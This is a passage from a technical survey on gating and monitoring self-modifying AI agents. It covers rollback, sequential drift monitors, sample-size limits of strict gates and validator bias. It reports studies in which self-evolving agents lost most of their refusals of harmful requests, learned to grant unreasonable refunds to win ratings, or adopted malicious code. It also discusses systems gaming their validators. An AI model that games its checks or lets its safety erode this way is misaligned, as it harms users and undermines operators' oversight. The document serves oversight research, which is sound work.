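5. **Swap.** MOSS restarts the assistant with the new code and checks it every 5 seconds for up to 90 seconds. Three passes in a row confirm the new version. Otherwise MOSS restores the last version known to work.

This gate is light in two ways. The replay covers only tasks that went wrong, so it can't reveal damage to tasks that used to go well. The health checks test whether the program is running and responding, not whether its answers are good. A candidate that runs smoothly but answers badly could pass within 15 seconds, and users would have to notice the bad answers themselves.

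MOSS has no canary stage. Cai and colleagues explain that each assistant is a single installation tied to its user's sessions, memory and passwords, so there is no group of users to split between versions. Running two versions side by side would mean copying that data or routing each session to a fixed version. Instead, the new version takes over the existing data. The user doesn't have to start over, but a rollback restores only the code and leaves in place whatever the bad version wrote to memory.

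In the case study, a single round raised the average score on four audit tasks from 0.25 to 0.61, where 0.75 is a pass. Two of the four were English and Chinese versions of the same task. Over three trials of each, the English score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, but the Chinese score rose only from 0.22 to 0.46. The four tasks served both as the failures to fix and as the final test, and the experiment granted the user's approval automatically. The case study shows that the pipeline can run from start to finish, but it included no live users and no rollback.

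User approval also shows consent more than it checks quality. The fix in the case study added 177 lines of code across three files, and few users could judge a change like that. *Code as Agent Harness* proposes sending risky changes to a human after an isolated trial and regression tests, which takes less of the reviewer's attention.

### Agentic Harness Engineering: predictions checked a round later

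*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system with no score gate before adoption. Every edit takes effect in the next round, but it comes with a written prediction of which tasks it will fix and which it might break. After that round, the system compares the prediction with the results and reverts edits that didn't work. Each edit is a separate entry in a version history, so the system can revert one file and keep the rest. The proposer can't edit the verifier, the logs or the model's settings, which rules out some easy ways of faking success.

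The experiment was a single run of ten rounds on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. With GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. That is the best of ten rounds on the same tasks that guided the edits, so part of the gain may be luck. On 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the final harness solved 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the starting one, a difference of two tasks. (In the published pseudocode, the system stores the newly edited harness as its best version on the strength of its predecessor's score, presumably a slip.)

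The predictions are more informative than the final score:

| Prediction | Share that came true | Same, random guesses | Share of actual changes foreseen | Same, random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edit will fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edit may break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The proposer predicted half of the fixes but only one in nine breakages. Some of the breakages were probably chance failures on tasks the agent usually solves, so the proposer's true success rate at predicting breakages may be higher. Even so, a monitor that covered only the tasks the proposer expected to break would miss most of the breakages, so the operator has to monitor everything the system does.

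It can also be hard to tell which edit to revert. Lin and colleagues tested the main groups of changes separately. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with only the new long-term memory and 53.3% with all the changes. The gap is only three tasks, but Lin and colleagues have a plausible explanation: several of the edits made the agent check its work again, and no single edit was at fault, but together they used up its time.

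### PROMOTE, HOLD and ROLLBACK over 38 runs

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate in regular use at one company. The gate tested an eight-agent marketing assistant that was not yet open to customers. Human developers changed the assistant, so it was not self-modifying, but the gate would work the same way for automatic edits. Every code merge triggered a test run of up to 133 questions. A build that met all five thresholds got PROMOTE. One that fell below 70% of any threshold got ROLLBACK, and anything in between got HOLD, which called for a human decision.

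| Measure | Needed for PROMOTE | ROLLBACK below | Worst result in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 80% | 56% | 91.5% |
| Keeping track of context | 90% | 63% | 100% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% | 96% |
| Answers with sources, where needed | 80% | 56% | 50% |
| Response time (95th percentile) | under 15 seconds | unclear | 14.6 seconds |

The gate promoted 36 builds, held none and refused two. It refused those two in the first two runs because only half of the answers that needed a source had one. The other four measures blocked nothing. Since the system had no customers yet, ROLLBACK here meant refusing a build, not withdrawing a version from users.

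These thresholds are loose. Task success was around 92% to 95% before the study, so a build could lose 12 points and still pass. They are also fixed, so releases stop if bio-creep takes task success below 80%.

We can't tell from this case how many bad builds the gate missed. No promoted build led to a ROLLBACK in a later run, but the same gate decided both promotions and rollbacks. A check on individual answers gives some reason to doubt the gate. A judge model reviewed 60 test cases and rejected 9 of the 40 that the gate had passed, for faults such as cut-off answers and invented product features. Of the two people who also reviewed the cases, one agreed with the gate slightly more often than chance, and the other no more often than chance. Part of the disagreement is harmless, because reviewers who read only the text can't see that an answer took too long. Maiorano sees the two kinds of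 check as complementary.

The case does show that such a gate is practical. A typical run took about seven minutes, and each extra question added six seconds. (Taken literally, the published pseudocode treats a long response time as good and would have promoted none of the 38 builds, so anyone who copies it should reverse that comparison.)

### How a monitor decides when to raise an alarm

After release, a monitor reads a stream of results and has to decide when a run of failures is more than bad luck. One of the oldest methods is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. Let x be 1 if a conversation fails and 0 if it succeeds. The monitor updates a running sum S after each conversation:

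S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

The constant k lies between the normal failure rate and the rate the operator wants to detect. If those are 10% and 20%, k can be 0.15. Each failure then adds 0.85 and each success subtracts 0.15. At the normal rate, the sum tends to fall and stays near zero. At 20%, it rises by 0.05 per conversation on average, and an alarm set at 4 typically goes off after 50 to 100 conversations. Raising the alarm level makes false alarms exponentially rarer but increases the detection delay only linearly.

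CUSUM requires the operator to know the normal rate. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), a 2007 method, estimates it from recent data. It keeps a window of results and tries every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. The window therefore grows while results are stable and shrinks after a change. In the basic version with a 5% error setting, the averages of two halves of 500 conversations each must differ by 15 points before ADWIN discards the older half. This method has a weakness in a self-modifying pipeline, because after it detects a decline and discards the older results, it compares new results against the lower level.

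Many teams run a significance test every day, which produces too many false alarms. If each day's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. An operator who rolls back at every alarm would often discard a version that had nothing wrong with it. Testing all the data collected so far, rather than each day's separately, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary test set to a 10% error rate. The error rate stayed within 10% when they tested once, but soon exceeded it when they tested repeatedly.

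A simple correction is to divide the 5% allowance equally among the tests, which gives each of 30 daily tests 0.17%. Dividing it into an infinite series of shrinking shares, like the error budget in the statistical Gödel machine, works without a fixed end date. But these corrections ignore that successive tests share most of their data, and in the simulations they were less sensitive than a method designed for continuous checking.

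That method is the confidence sequence, a range for the true failure rate that is valid at all times at once. Some versions use the same betting argument as PACE. Podkopaev and Ramdas turn it into a monitor as follows:

1. Measure the failure rate on labelled reference data and compute an upper bound for the true rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, the largest increase that isn't worth an alarm.
3. After each live result, or each batch, update a lower bound for the live failure rate.
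4. Raise an alarm when the live lower bound exceeds the reference upper bound plus the tolerance.

Suppose the reference rate is 10%, its upper bound is 12.5% and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm goes off once the lower confidence bound on the live rate is above 17.5%. If the live rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of a false alarm stays below the chosen limit, say 5%, however long the monitor runs.

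When the inputs keep changing, this guarantee applies to the average failure rate since the monitor started, so a long good period can hide a later problem. If a version fails in 10% of its first 10,000 conversations and in 30% afterwards, the average takes another 6,000 conversations to reach 17.5%. One remedy is to start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm when any of these tests detects a problem. The guarantee then becomes a minimum average time between false alarms, equal to one divided by the error limit. With a 5% limit, that minimum is only 20 observations, so the limit has to be far smaller.

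A self-modifying pipeline can restart the monitor at each commit instead. The reference rate should stay the same, though, because resetting it at each commit would prevent the monitor from detecting bio-creep.

### Alarms for any change and alarms for harm

Many drift detectors test for any change in the data, including the improvements a self-modifying pipeline is meant to make. If a commit cuts the failure rate from 10% to 4%, such a detector raises an alarm, and a pipeline with automatic rollback would undo the improvement. If the operator turns off automatic rollback, people get used to ignoring alarms.

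Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor raises an alarm only when failures increase. They tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits, using images altered in various ways. Shifting the digit slightly is perhaps the mildest alteration to a human eye, but it was the only one that consistently did serious harm to the network's performance. When they tested another network on photographs with artificial fog, only the thickest fog did serious harm. A detector that responds to any change couldn't distinguish these seriously harmful changes from milder ones. In a simulation, such a detector reacted in much the same way to a slow change that barely affected accuracy and to one that badly reduced it.

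One-sided monitors also react faster to worse problems. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in the error rate. Slight harm therefore takes longest to detect, and the control group is more useful than an alarm for catching it.

A one-sided monitor catches only problems that show up in the measure it tracks, so an operator who cares about failures, cost and safety needs a monitor for each. These monitors must share the allowance for false alarms. Alarms that respond to change in either direction are still useful as a prompt to check the inputs, as long as they don't trigger a rollback.

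### Finding out what moved

An alarm doesn't reveal whether the system, its inputs or the judge has drifted, and rolling back helps only if it was the system. Three checks can separate the causes:

1. Have the current judge score stored outputs again and compare with the scores it gave at the time. This comes first, because a changed judge distorts the other two checks.
2. Run the old version on new traffic. If a control group exists, its results already provide this.
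3. Run the new version on a fixed reference set for which earlier scores exist.

| Stored outputs, scored again | Old version on new traffic | New version on reference set | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores differ | Not yet reliable | Not yet reliable | The judge changed |
| Same scores | Still good | Worse | The commit did harm |
| Same scores | Still good | Still good | The commit fails on requests the reference set lacks |
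| Same scores | Worse | Still good | The inputs changed |
| Same scores | Worse | Worse | An outside service or the underlying model changed, or several causes at once |

The second and third rows call for a rollback. The fourth calls for new test tasks and probably for new edits, because the old version would do no better.

The checks require stored outputs, stored scores, exact version numbers for both agent and judge, and a measure of how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Snowflake's *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations* reports this variation, though it is a vendor's demonstration of its own product and uses synthetic data from a fictional lender. Across repeat runs on 40 questions with nothing changed, average scores moved by at most 0.03, but the agent called different tools on 11 of the questions. A steady average can therefore hide a lot of random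 variation, and a different result on one question is weak evidence that something has changed.

The same demonstration shows how an average can hide real damage. More detailed instructions fixed four targeted failures but broke retrieval in two groups of questions. The score for correct answers changed by only 0.024, less than the variation between identical runs. Snowflake recommends setting thresholds from measured variation and scoring the agent's choice of tools as well as its answers. A full evaluation costs about $12, so repeating it to measure the variation is affordable.

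### Agents that improve and become less safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence for monitoring a self-modifying agent after approval. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's own updates lead to harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They ran existing self-improvement methods on ordinary tasks and measured safety before and after.

After a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B collected lessons from three rounds of fixing software bugs, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Another method optimised the steps an agent uses to solve programming exercises over 20 rounds, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The optimised procedure, which generated three solutions and combined them, looked harmless, but it favoured the most detailed solution, which was often the most dangerous one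 when the request was harmful.

Agents also created risk through the tools they wrote or adopted. In 25 test cases, agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and then got a similar task in which security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of attempts at the second task were unsafe. When agents could adopt code with hidden malicious parts from public projects, the most careful model refused only 7% of the time.

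A gate that scores only task success would detect none of this, and production monitoring might not either. In one simulation, a customer-service agent learned from user ratings over 100 rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60, its behaviour on the safety tests had suddenly got much worse, because it now associated refunds with good ratings. A monitor that tracked user satisfaction would probably have shown an improvement. Each check used only ten test questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the logs support the explanation that refunds caused it.

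Retraining a model on its own data instead reduced safety gradually over 200 training steps, and no single step accounted for the decline. A monitor that compares each version with the one before could miss that decline, while a monthly check would find the refund problem too late. An operator therefore needs to run a fixed set of safety tests frequently and compare the results with a standard fixed before the first change.

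The remedies that Shao and colleagues tried helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. They did not test rollback, which should restore the earlier behaviour if the operator notices the problem and discards the memory as well as the code.

### Late labels, rare harms and lasting effects

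Monitoring the failure rate requires knowing which answers failed, and that can take weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts labels that arrive late or in batches, but it can't raise an alarm before they arrive. If labels take 14 days and the pipeline commits once a day, 13 more commits may be in place when the first commit's labels arrive, and a rollback may have to undo them all. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses the case of no labels. Operators can also watch faster signals such as complaints or repeated questions, but these can mislead, as the refund example shows. The safest option is to commit no faster than the labels arrive.

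Rare harms are a more serious problem for light gates. If a candidate leaks private data in one in 10,000 conversations, a canary of 800 conversations has only an 8% chance of including a leak. It would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. At 2,000 conversations a day, the full release would leak data about once every five days. Offline tests are better at catching such harms because testers can write hundreds of tasks that provoke them. A gate can therefore check ordinary quality lightly, but it should still test thoroughly for rare, severe failures.

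Rollback also can't recall an email, recover leaked data or undo a refund that a customer has already spent. It makes a false commit less harmful only to the extent that the agent's actions are reversible too. Operators can delay irreversible actions or require approval for them while a version is new. The rollback mechanism must also be outside the proposer's control. MOSS runs it in a separate process, outside the assistant being replaced.

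Users also adapt to a new version, which a short canary can't show. If an agent starts granting refunds more readily, few customers will know in the first week, but more will ask for refunds as they hear about it. A longer-running control group helps, though its members may hear the same news and change what they ask for. Such reactions also weaken the statistical guarantees of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which allow the inputs to change over time but require independent observations. Observations are not independent when people respond to earlier answers or to each other.

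Finally, a pipeline can test only a limited number of changes on real users. The greedy rule on 8 disagreements lets through about 7 of 20 worthless candidates. At eight days each, testing those seven one after another would take 56 days of canary releases and bring no benefit. In the loops that Hu and Tang studied, most rewrites after the first were no improvement, so a light gate there would fill the queue mostly with such changes. Running several canaries at once shortens the wait but exposes more users and makes harm harder to trace to one edit. A pipeline that proposes changes faster than it can test them on users needs a stricter gate before release.

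## How many real improvements a strict gate rejects

The number of good changes a strict gate rejects depends mostly on the size of the gains and the number of test tasks. Detecting small gains takes surprisingly many tasks.

### The number of tasks a small gain requires

Let ψ be the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree, and d the candidate's true gain. If ψ is 10% and d is 5 points, the candidate wins 7.5% of tasks and loses 2.5%. Count each win as +1, each loss as −1 and every other task as 0. The average over n tasks is the measured gain, and its standard error is √((ψ − d²)/n). A one-sided test at the 5% level accepts the candidate if the measured gain is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. To pass 80% of the time, the candidate's true gain must lie another 0.842 standard errors higher. Solving for n gives

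n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · (ψ − d²) / d²

For a gain of 5 points, that is 6.18 × 0.0975 / 0.0025, or about 240 tasks. For a gain of 1 point, it is 6.18 × 0.0999 / 0.0001, or about 6,200.

| True gain | Versions disagree on 5% of tasks | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 120 | 240 | 490 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,500 | 3,100 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,200 | 12,400 |

Some of the disagreement comes from randomness in the agent. Two identical copies that each solve a task 80% of the time will disagree on it in 32% of paired runs. Running each version several times per task and comparing the averages reduces this noise, which helps when tasks are scarcer than computing time.

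Many gates decide on a few dozen tasks. With 40 tasks and a 10% disagreement rate, the old and new versions differ on four tasks on average. The exact paired test needs at least five wins for the new version, even with no losses, so a gate using this test would accept a real gain of 5 percentage points about 8% of the time.

PACE's results fit this arithmetic. It caught the planted flaw worth 57 points in every run, but missed some of the gain from fixing the milder, 18-point flaw. An 18-point gain is about seven net wins on 40 tasks, just short of the eight straight wins PACE requires. ZayxShawn calls the gate the wrong tool when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one does more harm than a wrong commit. In that case, the operator should allow a higher error level or add tasks.

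### Repairs on failed tasks, changes on solved ones

Adding more tasks doesn't help every strict gate. Cai and colleagues show that once the system is good enough, one kind of rule rejects every candidate, even much better ones.

Their analysis splits a candidate's effect in two. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate. Then

overall gain = L + (1 − Z) × (average change on solved tasks)

where L, the contribution from failed tasks, is Z times the average change on those tasks. An agent may fail a task on one run and solve it on the next, so the split is proportional. A task that the incumbent fails 30% of the time counts 30% towards the failed group and 70% towards the solved group.

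The Two-Gate rule sets a threshold for each part. The estimate of L must be at least τ, and the average size of the change on solved tasks must be at most δ. The thresholds themselves must also satisfy

τ > ε_L + (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D)

where Z is now the measured failure rate and the three ε terms are bounds on the evaluation errors. In words, the required repairs must outweigh the largest loss that the rule would tolerate, plus the errors. The probability of adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent then stays below a limit fixed in advance.

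If the incumbent fails 30% of tasks, δ is 5 points, and each error is 1 point, then τ must exceed 0.01 + 0.71 × 0.06, or about 5.3 points. The gate would reject a candidate that repairs 4 points' worth of failures, even if it breaks nothing.

The rule also counts improvements on solved tasks as changes. If the incumbent solves every task 80% of the time and a candidate solves every task 90% of the time, success on solved tasks has changed by 10 points. That is twice the limit, so the rule rejects the candidate even though it is better on every task.

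### A ceiling at 93%

An agent that rarely fails has few failures left to repair, but the rule still demands enough repairs to cover the tolerated loss. Cai and colleagues derive a ceiling from this. Two-Gate can accept a candidate only if the incumbent's expected reward J satisfies

J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

where ε combines the evaluation errors. With pass/fail rewards, J is simply 1 − Z, and the condition becomes J < (1 − ε)/(1 + δ). For δ = 5% and ε = 2%, that is 0.98/1.05, or about 93%.

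| Incumbent's success rate | Failures left to repair | Repairs must exceed | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 points | 4.5 points | 9% |
| 80% | 20 points | 6.0 points | 30% |
| 90% | 10 points | 6.5 points | 65% |
| 93.3% | 6.7 points | 6.7 points | 100% |
| 95% | 5 points | 6.75 points | impossible |

At a baseline pass rate of 95%, the rule would reject even a candidate that never failed. It is already strict at 90%, where a candidate has to repair about two thirds of the remaining failures. A smaller δ raises the baseline limit, to 97% for δ = 1%, but it also excludes every candidate that changes solved tasks by more than 1 point on average.

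The ceiling comes from assuming that each candidate does all the damage the rule tolerates. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, Measured-margin, which subtracts the loss that the candidate actually shows on solved tasks. It accepts if

L − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(measured loss + its error) > 0

and if the measured loss stays within a set limit. With the same 2% evaluation error, the ceiling rises from 93% to 98%, and more testing raises it further. At 95%, a candidate that repairs half the failures and breaks nothing can now pass if the tests are precise enough. On the same data and with matching settings, Measured-margin accepts everything that Two-Gate accepts, with the same limit on errors. An operator might still prefer Two-Gate to keep behaviour on solved tasks from changing in either direction. PACE, and SAGE with equal weights, have no ceiling of this kind either, because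 they count a candidate's actual wins and losses.

### Why testing costs more near the top

Under any rule, confirming an improvement takes more tasks as the incumbent gets better. If an incumbent succeeds 90% of the time and a candidate repairs half its failures without breaking anything, the candidate wins on 5% of tasks. The exact test requires five such wins, and about 130 tasks give an 80% chance of seeing them. The same relative improvement takes about 670 tasks at 98% success and about 6,700 at 99.8%, so a tenfold drop in the incumbent's failure rate requires ten times as many tasks. If the versions also disagree at random on a fixed share of tasks, the same drop requires a hundred times as many, as in the table of sample sizes.

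Cai and colleagues prove that no validation procedure can avoid this growth in the worst case. Let u be the distance between the incumbent's expected reward and a perfect score. A procedure that rarely accepts bad candidates, but accepts a good one at least half the time, needs at least Z/(10u) runs on average to judge a bad candidate. The bound is useful only for its growth rate, because with Z at 20% and u at 0.1% it requires just 20 runs. (Z and u can differ because the theory lets the failure detector flag outputs that still earn reward.) In Cai and colleagues' example, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task that suffice for Measured-margin both grow roughly as 1/u².

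### 288 candidates and two acceptances

Measuring how many good candidates a strict gate rejects requires retesting the rejected ones. Cai and colleagues did this on DS-1000, a benchmark of Python data-science problems. GPT-5.4 mini proposed changes to its own harness in three ways, with 96 candidates for each. It wrote some independently, revised others using information about how its solutions ran, and revised the rest using both that information and whether each solution was correct.

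The target required repairs worth at least 5 points and an average change of at most 50 points on solved tasks. The gate tested each candidate on 48 tasks, with one run per task. The audit then tested every working candidate, accepted or not, on 56 other tasks, with three runs per task.

| How the model wrote the candidates | Met the target in the audit | 90% interval | Passed the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
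| Independently | 37 of 96 (39%) | 14–65% | 2 |
| Revision without correct answers | 25 of 96 (26%) | 3–48% | 0 |
| Revision with pass/fail results | 33 of 96 (34%) | 13–56% | 0 |

If we take the figures at face value, the gate rejected 93 of 95 qualifying candidates. At the gate's overall acceptance rate, a pipeline would need about 100 proposals for a 50% chance of at least one commit.

The true number of missed improvements is much less certain. The intervals are wide because the candidates come from only four groups of tasks, and some candidates probably met the target in the audit by luck. Meeting the target also doesn't guarantee an overall improvement. In one group, the incumbent had solved 17 of the 56 audit tasks, so a 50-point loss on those tasks would lower the overall score by 15 points, three times the gain required from repairs. A stricter target, with 10 points of repairs and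 a change of at most 25 points on the tasks the incumbent had solved, would guarantee a gain in that group. Across all four groups, 26 of the 288 candidates met this stricter target in the audit, and the gate accepted none of them.

The gate was so strict because it required evidence that the repairs were worth at least 5 points, not just more than zero. It also split its 5% error allowance among the upper and lower bounds on three measurements for each of the four candidates in a batch, which left about 0.2% per bound. A candidate then had to repair at least nine of the 48 tasks, an observed 19 points, to show that its repairs were worth 5 points. A candidate that truly repaired 10% of tasks, twice the target, would repair at least nine about one time in 20. At a true rate of 15%, the chance is only 29%.

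One rejected candidate turned out to be better. Cai and colleagues picked the three candidates with the strongest results in an earlier audit and tested them with new runs. The best raised successes from 56 to 89 out of 168 runs, a gain of nearly 20 points, with a lower confidence bound of 5.6. In its original validation, it had repaired seven of the 48 tasks, a gain of 14.6 points, but the gate rejected it because the lower bound was 3.8. The new runs did not confirm the target for the other two candidates, and the confirmed gain applies only to the 56 tasks in the audit.

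### Telling a lack of good candidates from a lack of evidence

Cai and colleagues use the same kind of retesting to find out whether the proposer or the gate is holding a pipeline back. They estimate reachability, the chance that one run of the proposer yields a qualifying candidate, as follows:

1. Hold the incumbent and its history fixed, and run the proposer many times.
2. Test every resulting candidate, including the rejected ones, on tasks that neither the proposer nor the gate has used.
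3. Compute a range for each candidate's repairs and another for its changes on solved tasks.
4. Count the candidates whose whole range meets the target, and those whose range at least allows it.
5. Widen the two shares by an allowance for the limited number of proposer runs. They are then a lower and an upper bound on reachability.

In a hypothetical case with 100 candidates, 30 certainly qualify, 45 possibly do (including those 30), and the allowance is 10 points, so reachability is between 20% and 55%. If the gate has accepted none of the candidates, the tests are too weak, and the operator needs more tasks or a less demanding rule. If no candidate certainly qualifies and only three possibly do, reachability is at most 13%, and the proposer is the more likely problem. If the range is 0% to 60%, the operator has to measure more before changing anything.

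The DS-1000 results suggest that evidence was the limiting factor, but they don't prove it, because the reported shares use point estimates rather than these bounds, and the new runs confirmed only one candidate. The audit used for this diagnosis was also large, at 48,720 runs, about 3.5 times as many as validation on 48 tasks.

### A cap on what the system can become

Testing a candidate more thoroughly does not limit what the next candidate may be. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, argue that this can make validation worthless, and propose a gate that also limits how flexible the system may become. (This is a different team from SAGE's.)

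One example is a learner that separates points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. Raising the polynomial's degree never worsens its best fit to the existing data, so a learner that rewards fit can keep raising it. With 40 labelled points, a polynomial of degree 39 can fit any set of labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on those points is no evidence that the learner will classify new points correctly.

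The paper measures this flexibility, called capacity, by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a family of predictors contains a perfect fit to every possible labelling. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. The main theorem states that learning from enough examples works for every possible distribution of data if and only if the combined capacity of all the predictors the system could reach through its own edits is finite.

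A validation margin alone can't replace the cap. The margin has to exceed the error in the measured scores, and since the system chooses among all reachable versions, it has to do so for all of them at once. For a family with capacity K and n validation tasks, that error is roughly

ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. If K can grow without limit, no fixed margin is large enough, because some reachable version fits the validation tasks by accident.

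Wang and colleagues therefore require each edit to keep the new version within a family whose capacity the operator capped in advance, and to lower the validation error by at least 2ε + τ. (They call this rule Two-Gate, but it differs from Cai and colleagues' rule of the same name.) With high probability, each accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ. The pipeline can also reuse the same validation tasks for any number of edits, as long as the operator fixed the family and the thresholds before seeing the tasks. Other strict gates need fresh data or an error budget to handle repeated edits.

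The gate is very strict. With K = 10, 1,000 tasks, a 5% chance of failure and the formula's unstated constant set to 1, ε is about 11 points, so a candidate must gain about 23 points plus τ. Reducing the 23 points to 5 takes about 21,000 tasks. The minimum gain also limits the number of commits. If the error starts at 30%, the best version in the family has an error of 10% and τ is 2 points, there can be at most ten commits.

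The cap can also forbid useful changes. If the right answer is a polynomial of degree 8 and the cap stops at 5, the system can't find it. For a coding agent, Wang and colleagues list retrieval memories, code templates, a planner and a verifier among the changes that can enlarge what the system can reach. These are also obvious ways to improve the agent. Changes to the learning rate or the stopping rule don't enlarge what it can reach, so they pass. The operator can raise the cap as more data comes in, and the system may then adopt a change the lower cap ruled out.

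For language-model agents, nobody has a practical way to set the cap. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because even though a single memorised list of answers has no flexibility, the set of all such lists can fit anything. Limiting the length of a skill document works in principle, because it leaves finitely many possible documents. But 300-token guides drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can have a capacity of up to about 5,000, and by the formula above, a 5-point margin would then require about 8 million tasks.

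Real proposers don't search all those documents for the luckiest one. In SkillOpt, Yang and colleagues found that scores on the selection tasks tracked scores on unseen test tasks from epoch to epoch. The nearest thing to a capacity cap with published results is their edit budget, which limits the size of each step rather than the final capacity. Removing the budget lowered scores by 1.8 to 4 points on three benchmarks, but a budget of 16 edits per step did at least as well as a budget of four, so these tests don't show that a tight limit helps. Wang and colleagues' theorem shows only that without a cap the guarantee fails for some distribution of data, which may not be the one a particular pipeline faces.

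### Why SAGE's stricter gate still ended higher

SAGE finished ahead of the greedy rule in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, which is surprising if strict gates reject so many good candidates. Part of the explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Of the two, only Cai and colleagues retested rejected candidates, and only Wang and colleagues, in the SAGE paper, compared the final scores of pipelines with different gates. SAGE may have missed many improvements and still won because the edits it accepted were good and the greedy rule's edits broke many solved tasks.

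The available gains were probably larger too. With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%, and its finished guides contained one to four accepted edits, so each edit added about 6 points or more on average. SAGE used the same proposer with other models, so its gains per edit may have been smaller.

SAGE probably also tested edits on more tasks, at least on ALFWorld, because Wang and colleagues followed SkillOpt's setup, which uses 140 selection tasks there. If the candidate and the current version get different results on 10% of tasks, a test on 140 tasks has 80% power to detect a gain of 6.5 points. With 48 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, even a candidate that wins every disagreement, and so gains 10 points, passes an exact test at the 5% level only 53% of the time.

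SAGE's rule may also have been less demanding than the one on DS-1000. It tests whether the wins exceed the weighted losses, while the DS-1000 rule tests whether the repairs are worth at least 5 points. The published bounds for the confirmed candidate on DS-1000 imply that it repaired seven tasks and broke one of the 16 that the incumbent had solved. At the 5% level, SAGE's test accepts that record if wins and losses have equal weight but rejects it if losses count double. PACE also rejects it, as would a 5% cap on broken tasks. Whether SAGE would have accepted this improvement therefore depends on settings that it tuned but did not publish.

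| Strict gate | Tasks per decision | Smallest record that passes | Real gains on offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE, large planted flaw | 40 | 8 wins, 0 losses | 57 points | Kept the full gain |
| PACE, milder flaw | 40 | 8 wins, 0 losses | 18 points | Kept 14 points |
| SAGE | Not reported | At least 5 wins, 0 losses at the 5% level | Probably several points per edit | 8.7 points above greedy |
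| McNemar gate of Hu and Tang, on TREC | 16 at the smallest | 5 wins, 0 losses | Most first rewrites helped | 7 to 12 points below greedy |
| Cai and colleagues, on DS-1000 | 48 | 9 repairs | Nearly 20 points for the one confirmed | Accepted 2 of 288 |

Strict gates did well where a real gain was large compared with the smallest record that passes the gate, or where the greedy rule accepted changes that did a lot of damage. They did badly where good candidates were common but the test set was too small to show their gains. None of these experiments tested gates near the maximum score, since the incumbent on DS-1000 solved only about a third of the tasks in the group with the confirmed candidate, and SAGE's final scores ranged from 45% to 87%.

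A rejected improvement may also be harder to find again. Under the greedy rule, removing SkillOpt's buffer of failed edits lowered scores by 1.6 to 4.6 points. But a stricter gate puts more real improvements into that buffer, which steers the proposer away from them for the rest of the epoch.

One remedy is to keep testing near misses instead of rejecting them. Under PACE's rules, a record of seven wins and one loss gives a wealth of 8.5, and three more wins without a loss would raise it to 28.8, above the threshold of 20. That would take about 20 more tasks at the rate the DS-1000 candidate repaired them. PACE can keep testing this way without raising its error rate.

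## When validator scores and production performance diverge

Testing near misses on more tasks helps only if the validator measures how well a candidate works for users, and every gate described so far depends on that. PACE, SAGE and SGM limit the chance of accepting a candidate through luck alone, but a candidate can score higher on any number of tasks without doing better work for users.

A gate compares two versions, so its decision depends on

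measured gain = true gain + change in the validator's bias + chance error

Bias is the error in a score that would remain even with unlimited tasks. If a validator gives every answer 5 points too many, the bias cancels out when two versions are compared. It doesn't cancel if an edit changes it. Suppose an edit makes the system 2 points worse for users but raises the validator's bias by 3 points. The expected measured gain is then 1 point. If the two versions disagree on 10% of tasks, a paired test at the 5% level accepts this edit about 1% of the time on 40 tasks, 80% of the time on 6,200 tasks, and almost always on 25,000. Adding tasks reduces chance error, which in this case makes the gate more likely to accept a harmful edit.

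An error budget has the same weakness, because it limits false commits as measured by the validator. The bias can change because the tests omit part of the real work, the tests are wrong, the system learns to satisfy the validator, the judge changes, or deployment changes the inputs.

### What the tests leave out

Suppose a test set covers 80% of what users ask for. An edit that gains 3 points on those requests and loses 15 on the rest lowers overall performance by 0.6 points, but the validator score rises by 3. Adding more tasks of the same kinds measures that gain more precisely but still misses the loss. In its announcement of an evaluation service for agents, Google warns that an agent can pass every test and still go wrong a week after launch, on inputs nobody wrote a test for.

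A test set can also contain the right tasks but omit a criterion that matters. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, counts a repair as correct if it passes the tests for that bug. The maintainers who decide what enters a project also care about readable code and side effects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

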